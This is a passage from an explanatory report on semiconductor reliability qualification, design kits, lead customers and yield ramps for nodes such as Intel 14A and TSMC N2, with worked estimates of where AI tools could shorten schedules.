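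Atoms can also move without any current, a process called stress migration. Metal shrinks more than the surrounding insulator when a wafer cools, which leaves the wires stretched, and holes slowly open to relieve the tension. The *Quality and Reliability Report* from Winbond, a Taiwanese memory maker, describes a test in which wires spent 1,000 hours at 250°C and no wire's resistance changed by more than 10%.

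### Qualifying the process and the product

Process qualification shows that the technology is durable, and product qualification shows the same for a particular chip made with it. JEDEC's foundry guidelines, formerly a single document called JP001 and now a series called JEP001, divide process qualification into two levels. The wear-out tests described above belong to the first level. In the second, engineers test a technology qualification vehicle, a complete circuit that is usually a large SRAM. Shauly recommends 2 megabits of SRAM at the 180-nanometre node and 512 megabits at 16 nanometres.

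A foundry doesn't have to repeat the wear-out tests for every product, or even for every metal layer. In Shauly's example, engineers expand a process from 10 metal layers to 12 by adding two of an existing type. They don't need new electromigration tests, but they should check for side effects such as wafer bending.

The basic standard for products is JESD47, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*, which JEDEC last revised in 2025. The table lists its main stress tests from the 2018 edition, so individual values may have changed since.

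| Test | Stress | Duration | Parts | Allowed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating life | 125°C, at maximum supply voltage | 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 77 | 0 |
| Early life | Same as operating life | 48–168 hours | Depends on the target, e.g. 1,833 for 500 failures per million | 0 for that sample, more for larger ones |
| Low-temperature life | Chip runs cool, at maximum frequency | 1,000 hours | 1 lot of 32 | 0 |
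| Hot storage | 150°C, without power | 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 25 | 0 |
| Damp heat | 85°C and 85% humidity, with power | 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 25 | 0 |
| Temperature cycling | −55 to 125°C | 700 cycles | 3 lots of 25 | 0 |

A part fails if it no longer meets its specification, even if it still works. The three lots can't be consecutive, because one good week in the fab is weak evidence of how normal production performs. Once a foundry has qualified a family of similar chips, it may qualify a new member with a single lot. Every product still needs its own short tests for damage from static electricity and for latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that a voltage spike can trigger.

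### The arithmetic of the standard life test

The operating life test takes 1,000 hours, or 42 days. To translate this into years of use, engineers divide the failure speed at the test temperature by the speed at the normal one. This gives the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = exp((Ea ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_stress))

JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), known as JEP122, lists activation energies for failure mechanisms. A common assumption is 0.7 electronvolts (eV). At that value, a chip stressed at 125°C (398 kelvin) ages about 78 times as fast as one used at 55°C (328 kelvin), so 1,000 hours of testing represent about nine years of use.

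That figure depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.4 eV, JEDEC notes, the factor falls to about 12 and the same test covers only 1.4 years. To cover Shauly's 100,000 hours through heat alone, engineers would need 53 days of testing if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, but almost a year if it is 0.4 eV. JEDEC therefore warns that passing the life test doesn't necessarily prove the required lifetime, and tells engineers to add the wear-out data from test structures.

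The sample size comes from a separate calculation. If a share p of all parts would fail the test, the probability that 231 parts chosen at random all pass is:

probability of no failures = (1 − p)^231

If 1% of parts would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in three lots of 77 is about 10%. Zero failures therefore gives 90% confidence that no more than about 1% of parts would fail. That is a loose limit, since 1% of a million chips is 10,000. The early-life test uses a larger sample because it is meant to detect much rarer defects. For automotive chips, Shauly gives a minimum of 2,400 parts without a failure.

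To allow one failure and keep the same 1% limit, engineers need about 390 parts instead of 231. JEDEC permits such larger samples, so one failed part doesn't have to end a qualification if the team planned for the larger sample.

However, testing more parts can't replace testing for longer. *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023), by a NASA engineer, calculates failure rates from the number of parts multiplied by the hours each one runs, so 2,310 parts tested for 100 hours count the same as 231 parts tested for 1,000. But the calculation assumes that parts fail at a constant rate, whereas parts that wear out work for a long time and then start to fail together. If wear-out begins after 500 hours of stress, a 100-hour test will miss it no matter how many parts the team uses.

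### Why more heat or voltage can't shorten the test indefinitely

Reliability tests take less time at higher temperatures. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the American chipmaker Analog Devices, gives an acceleration factor of 77 at 125°C and 258 at 150°C, both compared with use at 55°C. At those rates, about 12 days of testing at 150°C would be equivalent to 42 days at 125°C.

But each failure mechanism responds differently to heat, so a mechanism that hardly matters in normal use may take over during the test. For example, suppose that at 55°C one mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV would destroy a chip in 10 years, and another with 1.2 eV would need 1,000 years. The formula above gives these times to failure:

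| Temperature | 0.7 eV mechanism | 1.2 eV mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 55°C | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 125°C | 47 days | 210 days |
| 150°C | 14 days | 27 days |
| 175°C | 4.8 days | 4.2 days |

At 175°C, the chip fails first from a problem that would not occur in customers' use, so the engineers might reject a good process or spend months fixing the wrong fault.

Too much heat can also hide a problem. JEDEC warns that stress migration may disappear above 180°C, because the metal expands again and the wires are stretched less. Winbond's result at 250°C may therefore be less reassuring than it looks, depending on the metal. Hot-carrier damage is often worse in a cool chip, which is why JEDEC has a low-temperature life test.

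Raising the voltage also speeds up some failures more than others. In an example from Shauly's *Introduction to Environmental Reliability (Product Qualification)* (2025), engineers test chips for 48 hours at 125°C and 3.9 volts instead of the usual 55°C and 3.3 volts. One chip fails in the gate insulator and another because of a metal particle. The acceleration factor is about 470 for the insulator failure but only 40 for the particle failure, so the 48 hours are equivalent to 2.6 years of normal use for the first and less than three months for the second. If the engineers used 470 for both, they would greatly underestimate how often particles cause failures.

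Within these limits, JEDEC accepts shorter tests. For damp heat, engineers can replace 1,000 hours at 85°C with 96 hours at 130°C, at the same humidity. JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats the two as equivalent for parts that become saturated with moisture within 24 hours. This cuts the damp heat test from 42 days to 4, but it doesn't shorten the whole qualification, because the operating life test runs at the same time and still takes 42 days.

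### What happens after a failure

When a part fails, engineers first have to find out why. JEDEC lets them discount a failure unrelated to the stress, such as damage from careless handling. Otherwise they have to correct the cause and show that the correction works. If the fault is in the process, they need a new recipe, new wafers and another full test.

The table shows an illustrative case in which parts fail a check after 500 hours. It uses the 60-day fab time and the 14 days for analysis and decisions from the earlier full-flow cycle, and assumes another 10 days for packaging and first tests. In the last column, AI makes analysis and decisions ten times faster.

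| Event | Normal analysis | Faster analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Parts fail | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| New recipe ready | Day 35 | Day 22 |
| New wafers finished | Day 95 | Day 82 |
| Packaged parts ready | Day 105 | Day 92 |
| Second test finished | Day 147 | Day 134 |

Without the failure, the test would have ended on day 42. The failure adds 105 days, and faster analysis saves 13 of them. Most of the delay comes from making new wafers and repeating the test. If the team had held some wafers before the faulty step, it could also save some of the fab time.

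The second test can also fail, which helps explain why a qualification can take six months or more even though its longest standard test lasts six weeks.

### Which tests delay the node

Most of the stress tests overlap with other work. Engineers can begin wear-out tests on capacitors, transistors and wires during module development and integration, because these tests don't need a finished chip. Early results are useful even if the recipe later changes, since they show which materials are risky. The second-level tests can then run while customers are designing their products.

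The life, storage, humidity and temperature-cycling tests also run at the same time, on separate groups of parts. The early-life test doesn't need a separate start either. Chavali's *Design & Implementation of Universal or Common BIBs Methodology* (2018) describes putting parts from three or more lots through the early-life test first, then keeping the same parts under stress until they reach 1,000 hours.

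The last successful test is the hardest to overlap with other work, because the parts tested must come from the production process at the production site. If engineers change a recipe afterwards to improve yield, they may have to repeat some tests. An unfinished life test delays the node only when everything else is ready, including the fab and the first customer's chip.

TSMC's A14 seems to have plenty of spare time for reliability qualification. On the assumptions above, one round of making wafers, packaging, testing and analysis takes 126 days. Five consecutive rounds would fit between A14's SRAM result in July 2026 and the start of the half-year in which TSMC reportedly plans volume production. But TSMC hasn't published its qualification schedule, and a wear-out problem that forced it to change a material could take much longer to fix.

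### Predicting the result from partial data

If a program could predict the result of a 1,000-hour test after 200 hours, it would save 33 days. How well this could work depends on the failure mechanism. Drift is the easiest to predict because engineers can watch it from the start. It often follows a simple law:

drift = constant × hoursⁿ

Suppose a team can't tell whether n is 0.20 or 0.25. Its two predictions of the drift after ten years (87,600 hours) under the same conditions differ by 25% if it has measured for 1,000 hours, and by 40% if it has measured for only 100. A better statistical method could narrow the range of n, but it couldn't rule out a change in the law after the measurements end.

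Sudden breakdown gives less warning. An insulator may leak almost the same current for weeks and then fail in an instant, so the first 200 hours of data may contain little that a program can learn from. Training data are scarce here too, and data from the previous node may not help if the new one uses a different transistor or metal.

Published accuracy figures come from easier problems. Muench (2022), in *Performance Assessment of different Machine Learning Algorithm for Life-Time Prediction*, trained two neural networks to predict damage in the solder that connects a component to a circuit board. Errors were below 10% with 350 hours of training data, an eighth of what was available, and fell below 5% with more data. But the data came from a computer simulation of one simple resistor, and the networks predicted how much deformation had gradually built up in the solder, not when a joint would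 break.

Most other research uses AI after the stress tests or alongside them. In *Modeling and Predicting Transistor Aging under Workload Dependency using Machine Learning*, Genssler, Barkam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate a foundry's ageing model, so that chip designers could use it without seeing the foundry's secrets. The foundry still needs stress data to calibrate the original. In *Multilayer Perceptron Based Stress Evolution Analysis under DC Current Stressing*, Hou, Zhen and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to calculate how mechanical stress builds up in wires before electromigration opens a hole. This speeds up the simulation but doesn't replace measurements of real wires. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of the field, describes machine learning mainly as a tool for designing chips that age well and for managing them in use.

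JEDEC's 2018 edition gives three ways to meet a stress-test requirement. A company can run the test, show equivalent data from a larger sample, or use suitable data from related products. A forecast from an unfinished test isn't one of them. A separate JEDEC procedure, JESD94, covers designing tests around a known failure mechanism and a particular use. A company could try to justify a shorter test that way, with an AI model as part of its argument, but it would still need measurements to show that the model is right. The short damp-heat test is a precedent, since JEDEC accepted it on the basis that two conditions are physically equivalent.

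Companies can use predictions as a warning without JEDEC's permission. In the example above, parts failed at the 500-hour check on day 21. If a program had detected dangerous drift after 100 hours, the engineers could have begun the repair on day 4 and finished the second test 17 days earlier, which is more time than they would save by making the analysis and decisions ten times faster. A false alarm would lead to some extra analysis and perhaps an unnecessary lot, but the engineers could leave the original parts under stress while they checked.

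## Lead customers: design kits, trial chips and product qualification

Customers start designing chips for a process before it has passed its reliability tests. A large customer may begin two or three years before volume production, while the foundry is still changing its recipes. Foundries want a few such lead customers because real products expose faults that test chips miss, and because large orders pay for the fab.

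### Why foundries involve customers early

A product contains more kinds of layout pattern than a test chip, and often many more copies of each. Suppose a particular bend in a wire fails once in 10,000 copies. On a test chip with 100 copies, the bend spoils only 1% of the chips, and engineers could overlook it among other failures. In a product with 100,000 copies, each chip would have ten such faults on average, so almost no chips would work.

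Lead customers are just as important for financial reasons. Tom's Hardware writes that a chipmaker can recover the development cost of a leading-edge process only by making hundreds of millions of chips, far more than Intel sells. While customers were still trying out an early 14A design kit, chief financial officer David Zinsner said that Intel would "unlock the spend" on the node once demand became clearer, according to Wccftech. In July 2026, Intel said it had decided in the second quarter to commit fully to high-volume production in 2028, and mentioned progress with outside customers and rising demand for its own products. Customers can therefore delay a node even if its recipe is on time, because a fab that orders its machines late will also start late.

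Customers can also influence the technology itself. John Pitzer, who runs Intel's investor relations, divides the life of a node into definition, development and high-volume manufacturing. Wccftech reported him as saying that outside customers joined 18A only during development, but are helping to define 14A. If a phone chip needs a low-leakage transistor that Intel's own processors don't, its designers can ask for one during definition, when adding it is still fairly cheap.

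### From the early design kit to PDK 1.0

A process design kit (PDK) contains transistor models, design rules and files that design software uses to check a layout. In Design & Reuse's *What Is the Intel 14A PDK 0.9, and Why Does It Matter*, Ali Farhang, who oversees Intel's kits, calls the releases a clock for the whole project. Process engineers, software suppliers and customers plan their work around them.

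The earliest kits are based mostly on simulation. Customers use them to estimate how large and fast a chip would be and to decide whether the node suits them. Intel had given lead customers an early 14A kit by April 2025, and several intended to build test chips (Intel, 2025). Designers typically begin test chips with version 0.5 of a kit, according to Shilov (2026), a journalist at Tom's Hardware.

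For version 0.9, the foundry checks the models and rules against measurements of real wafers. Ben Sell, who leads 14A's development, told Design & Reuse that many customers wait for this version to start designing a product. Version 1.0 means the foundry considers the process on track for high-volume manufacturing.

| Version | Main basis | What customers do with it | Date for Intel 14A |
|---|---|---|---|
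| Early kit | Simulation | Compare nodes, plan test chips | By April 2025 |
| 0.5 | Simulation and early wafers | Design test chips | First half of 2026 |
| 0.9 | Measured wafers | Start product designs | October 2026 |
| 1.0 | Process on track for volume | Finish and check product designs | First quarter of 2027 (planned) |

Better measurements let designers leave smaller safety margins. Suppose a model predicts that a signal takes 200 picoseconds to cross a circuit, with an uncertainty of 10%. The designer has to allow 220 picoseconds, which limits the chip to 4.5 gigahertz. If measurements reduce the uncertainty to 4%, the designer can allow 208 picoseconds and run the same circuit at 4.8 gigahertz. A customer that starts designing before these measurements are available gains time but may have to accept a slower chip or redo part of the design later.

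### Trial chips and first silicon

A customer often puts test circuits on a shuttle, a batch of wafers that several customers share, before paying for a whole product. A scanner exposes an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, enough for 30 designs of 5 by 5 millimetres. If a set of masks costs $30 million, an assumed figure, 30 customers splitting it equally pay $1 million each.

Shuttles leave on fixed dates. If they leave every three months, a customer that misses one by a week waits almost three months for the next. Design software that saves a week could therefore save about three months if it lets the customer make an earlier shuttle, and no time otherwise. The trial chips take another four or five months to come back at ordinary fab speed, so results from a test chip designed with version 0.5 of the design kit may arrive only when version 0.9 is ready.

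When a product design is complete, the customer releases it for mask making, a step called tape-out. The fab makes the first wafers, another factory packages the chips, and engineers check whether they start, run their software and reach their planned speed. In 2024, Intel reported that its first two 18A products, the Panther Lake laptop processor and the Clearwater Forest server processor, had booted operating systems less than two quarters after tape-out.

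A chip that can run an operating system is still far from being a product. Intel expected both processors to enter production in 2025, but says it launched Clearwater Forest only in the second quarter of 2026. That was more than a year and a half after the chip first ran an operating system. Intel did not say how much of this time went to the process, the design or the packaging.

Engineers spend part of this period looking for design errors. They also test chips from wafers on which the foundry has deliberately made the transistors faster or slower than normal. If the design works only on average wafers, many chips made later will fail even though the process is within its limits.

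Fixing an error usually requires new masks. Chipmakers label each version, or stepping, with a letter and a number, starting with A0. A1 usually changes only the wiring, while B0 also changes the transistors. In the earlier example of a 60-day lot, wafers reach the first metal layer on day 40. If the team has held some wafers at that point, it can make an A1 in about 30 days, including ten for the masks. A B0 takes about 70 days because the fab has to start with new wafers.

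Intel sold its Core Series 3 processors in their A-stepping. Mujtaba reports in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Threatens to Fire Anyone Whose Chip Exceeds B0* that Tan has made fewer revisions a company policy. AI could help by finding errors before tape-out. Preventing one B0 revision would save those 70 days as well as the time for packaging and repeated tests.

### Product qualification beside process development

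The final version of the chip has to pass product qualification. It goes through the standard stress tests, and the customer runs it in a real phone or server, often with demanding software and at extreme temperatures. The customer also checks that chips from different lots behave alike before approving the chip for shipment.

The table follows a hypothetical outside customer that starts a product when version 0.9 of the 14A design kit comes out. The six months from tape-out to a running chip match Intel's experience with 18A. The other durations are estimates, and the first assumes the customer has already planned the chip and tried some circuits with version 0.5.

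| Customer's step | Months | Finished | Process development at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the design | 12 | October 2027 | PDK 1.0, then preparation for risk production |
| Make, package and start first chips | 6 | April 2028 | Intel makes its own early products and improves yield |
| Test and find errors | 3 | July 2028 | Preparation for volume, or volume production |
| Make and check a revision | 4 | November 2028 | Volume production of Intel's products, if on schedule |
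| Qualify and approve the product | 4 | March 2029 | Further yield improvement |

The whole sequence takes 29 months. If the first version is good enough to sell, the customer skips the revision and finishes in November 2028. Halving the design time would save six months in either case, provided the fab had capacity for the chip at the earlier date.

### Two schedules for Intel 14A

Published dates for 14A seem to conflict. In May 2026, Tan gave 2028 for risk production and 2029 for volume production, according to TechSpot. In July, Intel gave the second half of 2027 for risk production and 2028 for volume production. Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* (2026) treated this as an acceleration, although Intel had said it was still "on track".

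The dates probably describe different customers. Intel's July dates for risk production apply to its own products. In another July report, TechSpot (2026) gave 2028 and 2029 for outside customers, the same years Tan had mentioned in May. Joo (2026), in *Intel Accelerates 1.4nm Foundry Push, Targets Mass Production in 2029*, also linked the later date to discussions about customers' volumes and designs. Intel may also have brought some work forward, since it committed to 2028 during the second quarter.

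A gap of about a year makes sense. Tan said that Intel's own designers would receive version 0.9 before outside customers to "clean the pipe", meaning to find the kit's problems first, TechSpot reported. Those designers were already working on 14A products by late August, according to Zinsner's remarks in IBTimes Australia. Based on the durations above, an outside customer that waited for the October release would reach the market in late 2028 or early 2029.

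Even Intel's own schedule may leave little of 2028 for volume production. Pitzer said on 1 December that risk production for internal products would start at the end of 2027, according to IT之家's *英特尔 Iron Rapids 至强处理器曝光* (2026). The Chinese news site inferred that finished products would appear around the end of 2028. Pitzer promised another update once Intel had made and measured the wafers.

At the same investor conference, Zinsner said some foundry customers, whom he didn't name, were considering buying shares in Intel (EconoTimes, *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments*, 2026). The customers want to secure production capacity, and prepayments are another option, according to Shilov's *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (2026). Intel says it doesn't need the money. These discussions suggest that demand is serious, but they don't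 show that anyone has ordered 14A wafers.

The firmest recent agreement is for a different process. According to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026), Tan said in November that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A, and the company's technology chief later specified that the deal was for 18A-P, an improved version. Intel didn't name that customer either, or explain how the deal differed from one the Japanese chip designer Socionext had announced in August.

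*英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026), from the Chinese site 快科技, reports that Tesla has confirmed it will use Intel's 14A process in its Terafab project, and calls Tesla the first major customer. It gives no order size or delivery date. Weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware had noted that Intel had identified no customer committed to making products on 14A and had disclosed no customer tape-outs. Tesla's plan is therefore stronger evidence that it is interested in 14A than that it has placed a binding order.

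### Apple, AMD and the first N2 products

TSMC can usually count on large customers for a new node. AMD announced in April 2025 that Venice, a server processor planned for launch in 2026, was the first high-performance computing chip to tape out and run on TSMC's N2 node. AMD had working chips roughly six to eight months before N2 entered volume production.

Apple's part in N2 is harder to document because it keeps its chip plans secret until it launches a product. Journalists had long reported that its 2026 iPhone processor would be one of the first N2 chips. But for the previous node, N3, the dates are public. TSMC started volume production at the end of December 2022, and Apple began selling its first phones with an N3 processor in September 2023.

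A yearly phone launch sets a strict deadline for the foundry. Suppose phones go on sale in late September and the assembly factories need chips by early July to build up stock. If wafers spend 120 days in the fab and packaging and testing take another month, the first volume wafers have to start in early February. If the node isn't ready until May, the phone maker will probably use an improved version of the old node and wait a year for the new one, rather than launch three months late.

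Because of the same deadline, finishing a node earlier may not help that customer. A process that is ready in October instead of January still supplies the phones released the following September. The foundry may use the extra months to improve yield or serve another customer. AI would bring the phone forward by a year only if it moved the process from after the February deadline to before it.

Server chips have more flexible launch dates, so a company like AMD can more easily use a gain of one or two months, although the rest of the server must also be ready. Having both kinds of customer lowers the risk to TSMC that expensive machines stand idle while one product waits for its launch.

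### What a late rule change costs

Sometimes a foundry finds that a pattern it has allowed doesn't print reliably. It can improve the process or change the design rules to forbid the pattern. A stricter rule can force every customer to change its layout, while relaxing a rule causes little trouble because existing designs still comply.

If the foundry increases the minimum gap between two wire ends, the team that supplies the standard cells has to redraw those that break the new rule. Some become wider and no longer fit in the finished layout, so software has to move neighbouring cells and reroute the wires between them. Rerouting can lengthen the wires, which delays signals, and the designers then have to check the chip's timing again. They may also have to wait for revised versions of the ready-made blocks they license from other companies, such as a memory interface.

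The assumed times in the table are 21 days to revise the cells, 56 days to repeat the layout and checks, and 80 days for new masks, a high-priority lot and packaging. In the last column, AI speeds up the design work tenfold.

| When the rule changes | Delay | Delay with faster design |
|---|---|---|
| Before layout begins | 21 days | 2 days |
| Near the end of layout | 77 days | 8 days |
| After the first wafers are finished | 157 days | 88 days |

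The foundry has to count this lost work for every customer. If ten customers each have 100 engineers working on a product, an 11-week delay uses up about 210 years of engineering work. The foundry may therefore keep a poor design rule and spend longer improving the process, even if the stricter rule would have solved the problem immediately.

A late change can also damage a customer's trust in the foundry. Farhang told Design & Reuse that choosing a foundry is one of the most important decisions for a company without its own fab. If the company has to redraw its chip twice, it may choose another foundry for its next chip.

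### When faster chip design brings a node forward

Volume production needs a working process, a fab with enough machines and at least one approved product:

start of volume production = latest of (process ready, fab ready, first product ready)

Suppose the process and fab will be ready in June 2028, and the first product in April 2028. If AI shortens the product's design by three months, the chip will be ready in January, but volume production still can't start until June. If the product would otherwise have been ready in September, saving three months would bring volume production forward to June, and saving a fourth would not bring it forward any further.

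AMD's early N2 chips suggest that design was not the main obstacle for that node, though a running chip may still need a revision and months of qualification. With 14A, design is more likely to delay outside customers, because Intel plans to be making its own products by the time their chips are ready. Faster design tools could bring those customers' chips to market sooner without changing the node's first production date. Intel and Cadence are already working on AI-driven design tools for 14A, according to Tom's Hardware, but the article doesn't estimate how much time the tools will save.

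Faster chip design could help process development indirectly, because late rule changes would cause less rework. In the earlier example, a customer starts with version 0.9 in October 2026 and needs a year to reach tape-out. If the design took only four months, the customer could wait for version 1.0 in March 2027 and still tape out in July, three months earlier than before. The foundry would have five more months to change its rules without making that customer redraw its chip.

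But a foundry can't let all its customers wait that long. It needs some real designs while it can still change the rules, because those designs reveal faults that its own test chips don't. Lead customers could use faster tools to submit more trial layouts during that period. Software can check those layouts for known problems within hours, but the foundry will find unknown ones only after it puts the designs on wafers.

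## Risk production and the ramp to volume

Once a customer's design is finished, the foundry can begin risk production, which tests the process on a real product. During the ramp that follows, the fab adds machines and starts more wafers every month. Rapidus, for example, plans to begin volume production at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*.

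Engineers can learn things from this many wafers that they could never learn from a few development lots. But they also have to make many machines behave alike, and each lot takes longer because production fabs keep their machines busy, even though this makes lots wait in queues.

### More machines to match

A development line may have one machine for a critical etch, while a volume fab may need ten, each processing wafers in several chambers. The same recipe gives slightly different results in each chamber, partly because chamber parts wear at different rates. In tool matching, engineers adjust the chambers until the results agree.

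Suppose a trench fails if its width is more than 1 nanometre off target. Within one chamber, the width varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 nanometres, so about 1 trench in 1,200 fails. If the average width also varies between chambers with a standard deviation of 0.3 nanometres, the overall standard deviation rises to 0.42 nanometres and about 1 trench in 54 fails, although each chamber is as consistent as before.

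Engineers can find a bad chamber sooner at higher volume. Suppose yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and one chamber out of ten lowers it by 5 points. After 100 wafers have gone through that chamber, engineers know its average yield to within about 1 point, so they are unlikely to mistake the loss for chance. The fab has to finish about 1,000 wafers for 100 of them to go through that chamber. This takes two months on a development line that finishes 500 wafers a month, five days at 6,000 a month, and little more than one day at 25,000.

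A fault found late also affects more wafers at high volume. If a fab starts 25,000 wafers a month and each takes 120 days, it holds 100,000 unfinished wafers. Suppose a recipe goes wrong at a step that wafers reach on day 40 of processing, and electrical tests on day 80 reveal the fault. By then, about 33,000 wafers have gone through the faulty step. Even if engineers correct the recipe at once, the first good wafers need another 80 days to reach the end of the line.

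### Why volume production can start at a poor yield

A wafer costs about the same to make however many of its chips work. At a yield of 80%, each working chip therefore costs 25% more than it would at 100%, and at 40% it costs two and a half times as much. A chipmaker may still prefer to sell chips while they are expensive to make rather than wait for yield to improve.

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) compared the cost of being late with the cost of poor yield for eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips. Prices fell so fast that the producers using these processes received $93 to $112 less per chip in their first month than the market had paid when the product first appeared in 1989. Poor yield usually cost much less. At an assumed cost of $1,000 per wafer, a chip cost about $15 before yield losses. In seven of the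 eight processes, poor yield always added less than $14 per chip compared with the producer with the best yield. In the eighth, it added as much as $1,466.

These figures exaggerate the cost of a short delay because they compare each producer with the first seller rather than with a rival a month or two ahead. They also come from the memory market of the early 1990s. Still, they help explain why a company might announce volume production while its yield is well below the level it eventually expects.

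### Two companies that moved a process into production

Appleyard and colleagues also studied how two chipmakers developed a process and transferred it to a high-volume fab. They gave the companies the pseudonyms Supreme Technologies and Multiplex Electronics.

Supreme developed a memory process in a small development fab. About 90% of the steps were new, compared with a more typical 50–55%. The fab had no more than one each of several critical machines, so experiments queued. Supreme also sent its chips abroad for packaging, where the small test lots got low priority, which delayed the reliability tests. Managers were still discussing the size of the memory cell when the transfer to production began. In the six months before the transfer, they had also switched to a different production fab, which used wafers of a different diameter. The process qualified about three years after the project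 began, a year late.

Multiplex built a new fab for each process, developed the process there and then ramped it in the same building. After several months, it transferred the process to a larger fab. Engineers from the larger fab had already spent six months to a year at the first site helping with the ramp, and they brought that experience back with them. During the transfer, the two fabs partly processed more than 200 test wafers to check that their results matched. The original fab kept running the process for at least another year as a reference.

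| | Supreme Technologies | Multiplex Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Product studied | Memory | Logic |
| New steps | About 90% | 30% or less (target) |
| Development site | Small development fab | Fab that also begins volume production |
| Wafers per week at transfer | Up to seven times fewer than Multiplex | Comparable to some of Supreme's volume fabs |
| Visits by production engineers | Weeks before the transfer | 6–12 months |
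| Machines at the two sites | Different wafer sizes | Duplicated as closely as possible |
| Outcome or target | About a year late | Yield at the new fab within 1% of the old one (target) |

The comparison shows how a poor transfer can slow a node, but not how much each practice matters. Supreme's process was far more ambitious, so it might have been delayed even in a better fab. The paper gives Multiplex's 1% target but not how often the company met it.

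A broader statistical analysis by Hatch and Mowery in 1995, summarised by Appleyard and colleagues, found better progress in reducing defects at companies that had a separate development fab, put it on the same site as the production fab and used identical machines in both. These links were weaker for makers of custom chips, and large differences between companies remained unexplained. Fabs that started with a very high defect density found it hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes.

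Hatch and Mowery also found that a fab's improvement depended on more than the number of wafers it made. It learned faster when managers gave engineers more time to run experiments and solve problems. But those engineers then had less time for older processes in the same fab, which improved more slowly. If AI software takes over part of the analysis, a fab may be able to ramp a new process without neglecting the old ones. However, the study measured the work of engineers, so it doesn't show how well software would replace them.

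Experiments also take up machine time that the fab could use for products. In the third year of its project, Supreme ordered the development fab to make chips for sale, and learning slowed. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month at a yield of 50% and reserves 1,000 of them for experiments. It loses a tenth of its sales at first, but sales return to their earlier level once the yield reaches 56%, and the fab keeps the higher yield after the experiments end. Deciding how many wafers to reserve is hardest early in the ramp, when chips fetch the highest prices and engineers have the most to learn.

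### Copying the development line

Intel calls its strict version of equipment matching Copy Exactly. A production fab has to reproduce the development line's machines, settings and materials, even if local engineers think they know a better way. If the yield differs between the two sites, the engineers have fewer possible causes to check. They can still improve the process with approval, and Intel tries to make the same change at every fab that runs the process.

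Copying has drawbacks. Multiplex, which had a similar policy, took about six years to put it in place, and sometimes adopted better machines later because it couldn't yet install them everywhere. Appleyard and colleagues also worried that such strict control would discourage engineers in the production fabs. Multiplex still had to let some settings differ because its fabs were at different altitudes and temperatures.

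Written instructions aren't enough to transfer a process, because they often describe the recipe that worked and leave out the failed experiments. Those may exist only in an engineer's notebook or memory, so companies send people between fabs. An AI system that could search every past experiment would replace some of these visits, but only if the development team had recorded its failures.

### TSMC's N2 and A16

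TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (April 2026) reported that five TSMC fabs would begin ramping N2 that year. TSMC said that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, but this doesn't show how high the yield was.

TSMC's revenue from N2 roughly tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, as N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% and total revenue grew by 16%. The low starting share isn't evidence of a poor yield, because if wafers take 120 days, those that TSMC started in December 2025 came out only in April 2026. According to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, stable production of N2 chips for Apple began only in the summer of 2026. That was at least two quarters after the official start of volume production.

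TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4% in the third quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of N2 chips. A new node can lower the margin either because its yield is poor or because the company is paying for new machines that aren't yet fully used, so the fall alone is weak evidence about N2's yield.

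In October, Wei said the yield was good and that he expected TSMC's capacity for N2 and its variants to more than double in 2027, according to *台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a summary of the earnings call in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. N2's output will therefore keep growing for well over the four quarters that Hutcheson found for older nodes. This doesn't necessarily mean TSMC is learning more slowly, since it is still adding fabs.

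A16, which adds backside power to a process much like N2P, should follow closely. In August, International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* relayed a Taiwanese report that TSMC had finished developing and checking A16 and expected to start mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. That timing matches TSMC's earlier plan for the second half of the year. As of early December, it was unclear whether production had started. If TSMC starts the first volume wafers in December, they will probably be finished around April 2027.

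### How fast is Intel's 18A improving?

In late 2025, Intel began making its Panther Lake processors in small numbers at its development site in Oregon and started the high-volume ramp in Arizona. That November, Pitzer said yields on a new ramp improved by an industry average of about 7% a month. He said Panther Lake was now following that curve after a period of erratic progress, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*.

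Pitzer gave no starting yield, and 7% a month could mean percentage points or a relative increase. We can check both against the 70% that Tan gave for 18A in November 2026, assuming both men meant the same kind of yield. Seven percentage points a month would add 84 points in a year, so the yield can't have risen that fast over the whole year. A relative increase of 7% a month would multiply the yield by 2.25 in a year, so the yield would have been about 31% in November 2025. That is possible, but Intel hasn't confirmed it.

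Intel also had trouble making the yield consistent. In March 2026, Zinsner said some wafers were yielding "a lot less" and others "a lot more", as Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reported. Intel expected to reach industry-standard yields only in 2027. In June, Zinsner admitted that the company had tried to take too big a step with 18A. It had since switched to stabilising performance before raising the yield month by month, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026).

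Stabilising first makes sense because large differences between wafers hide small improvements. In the earlier example, engineers needed 100 wafers from one chamber to detect a loss of 5 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 20 points instead of 10, they would need 400.

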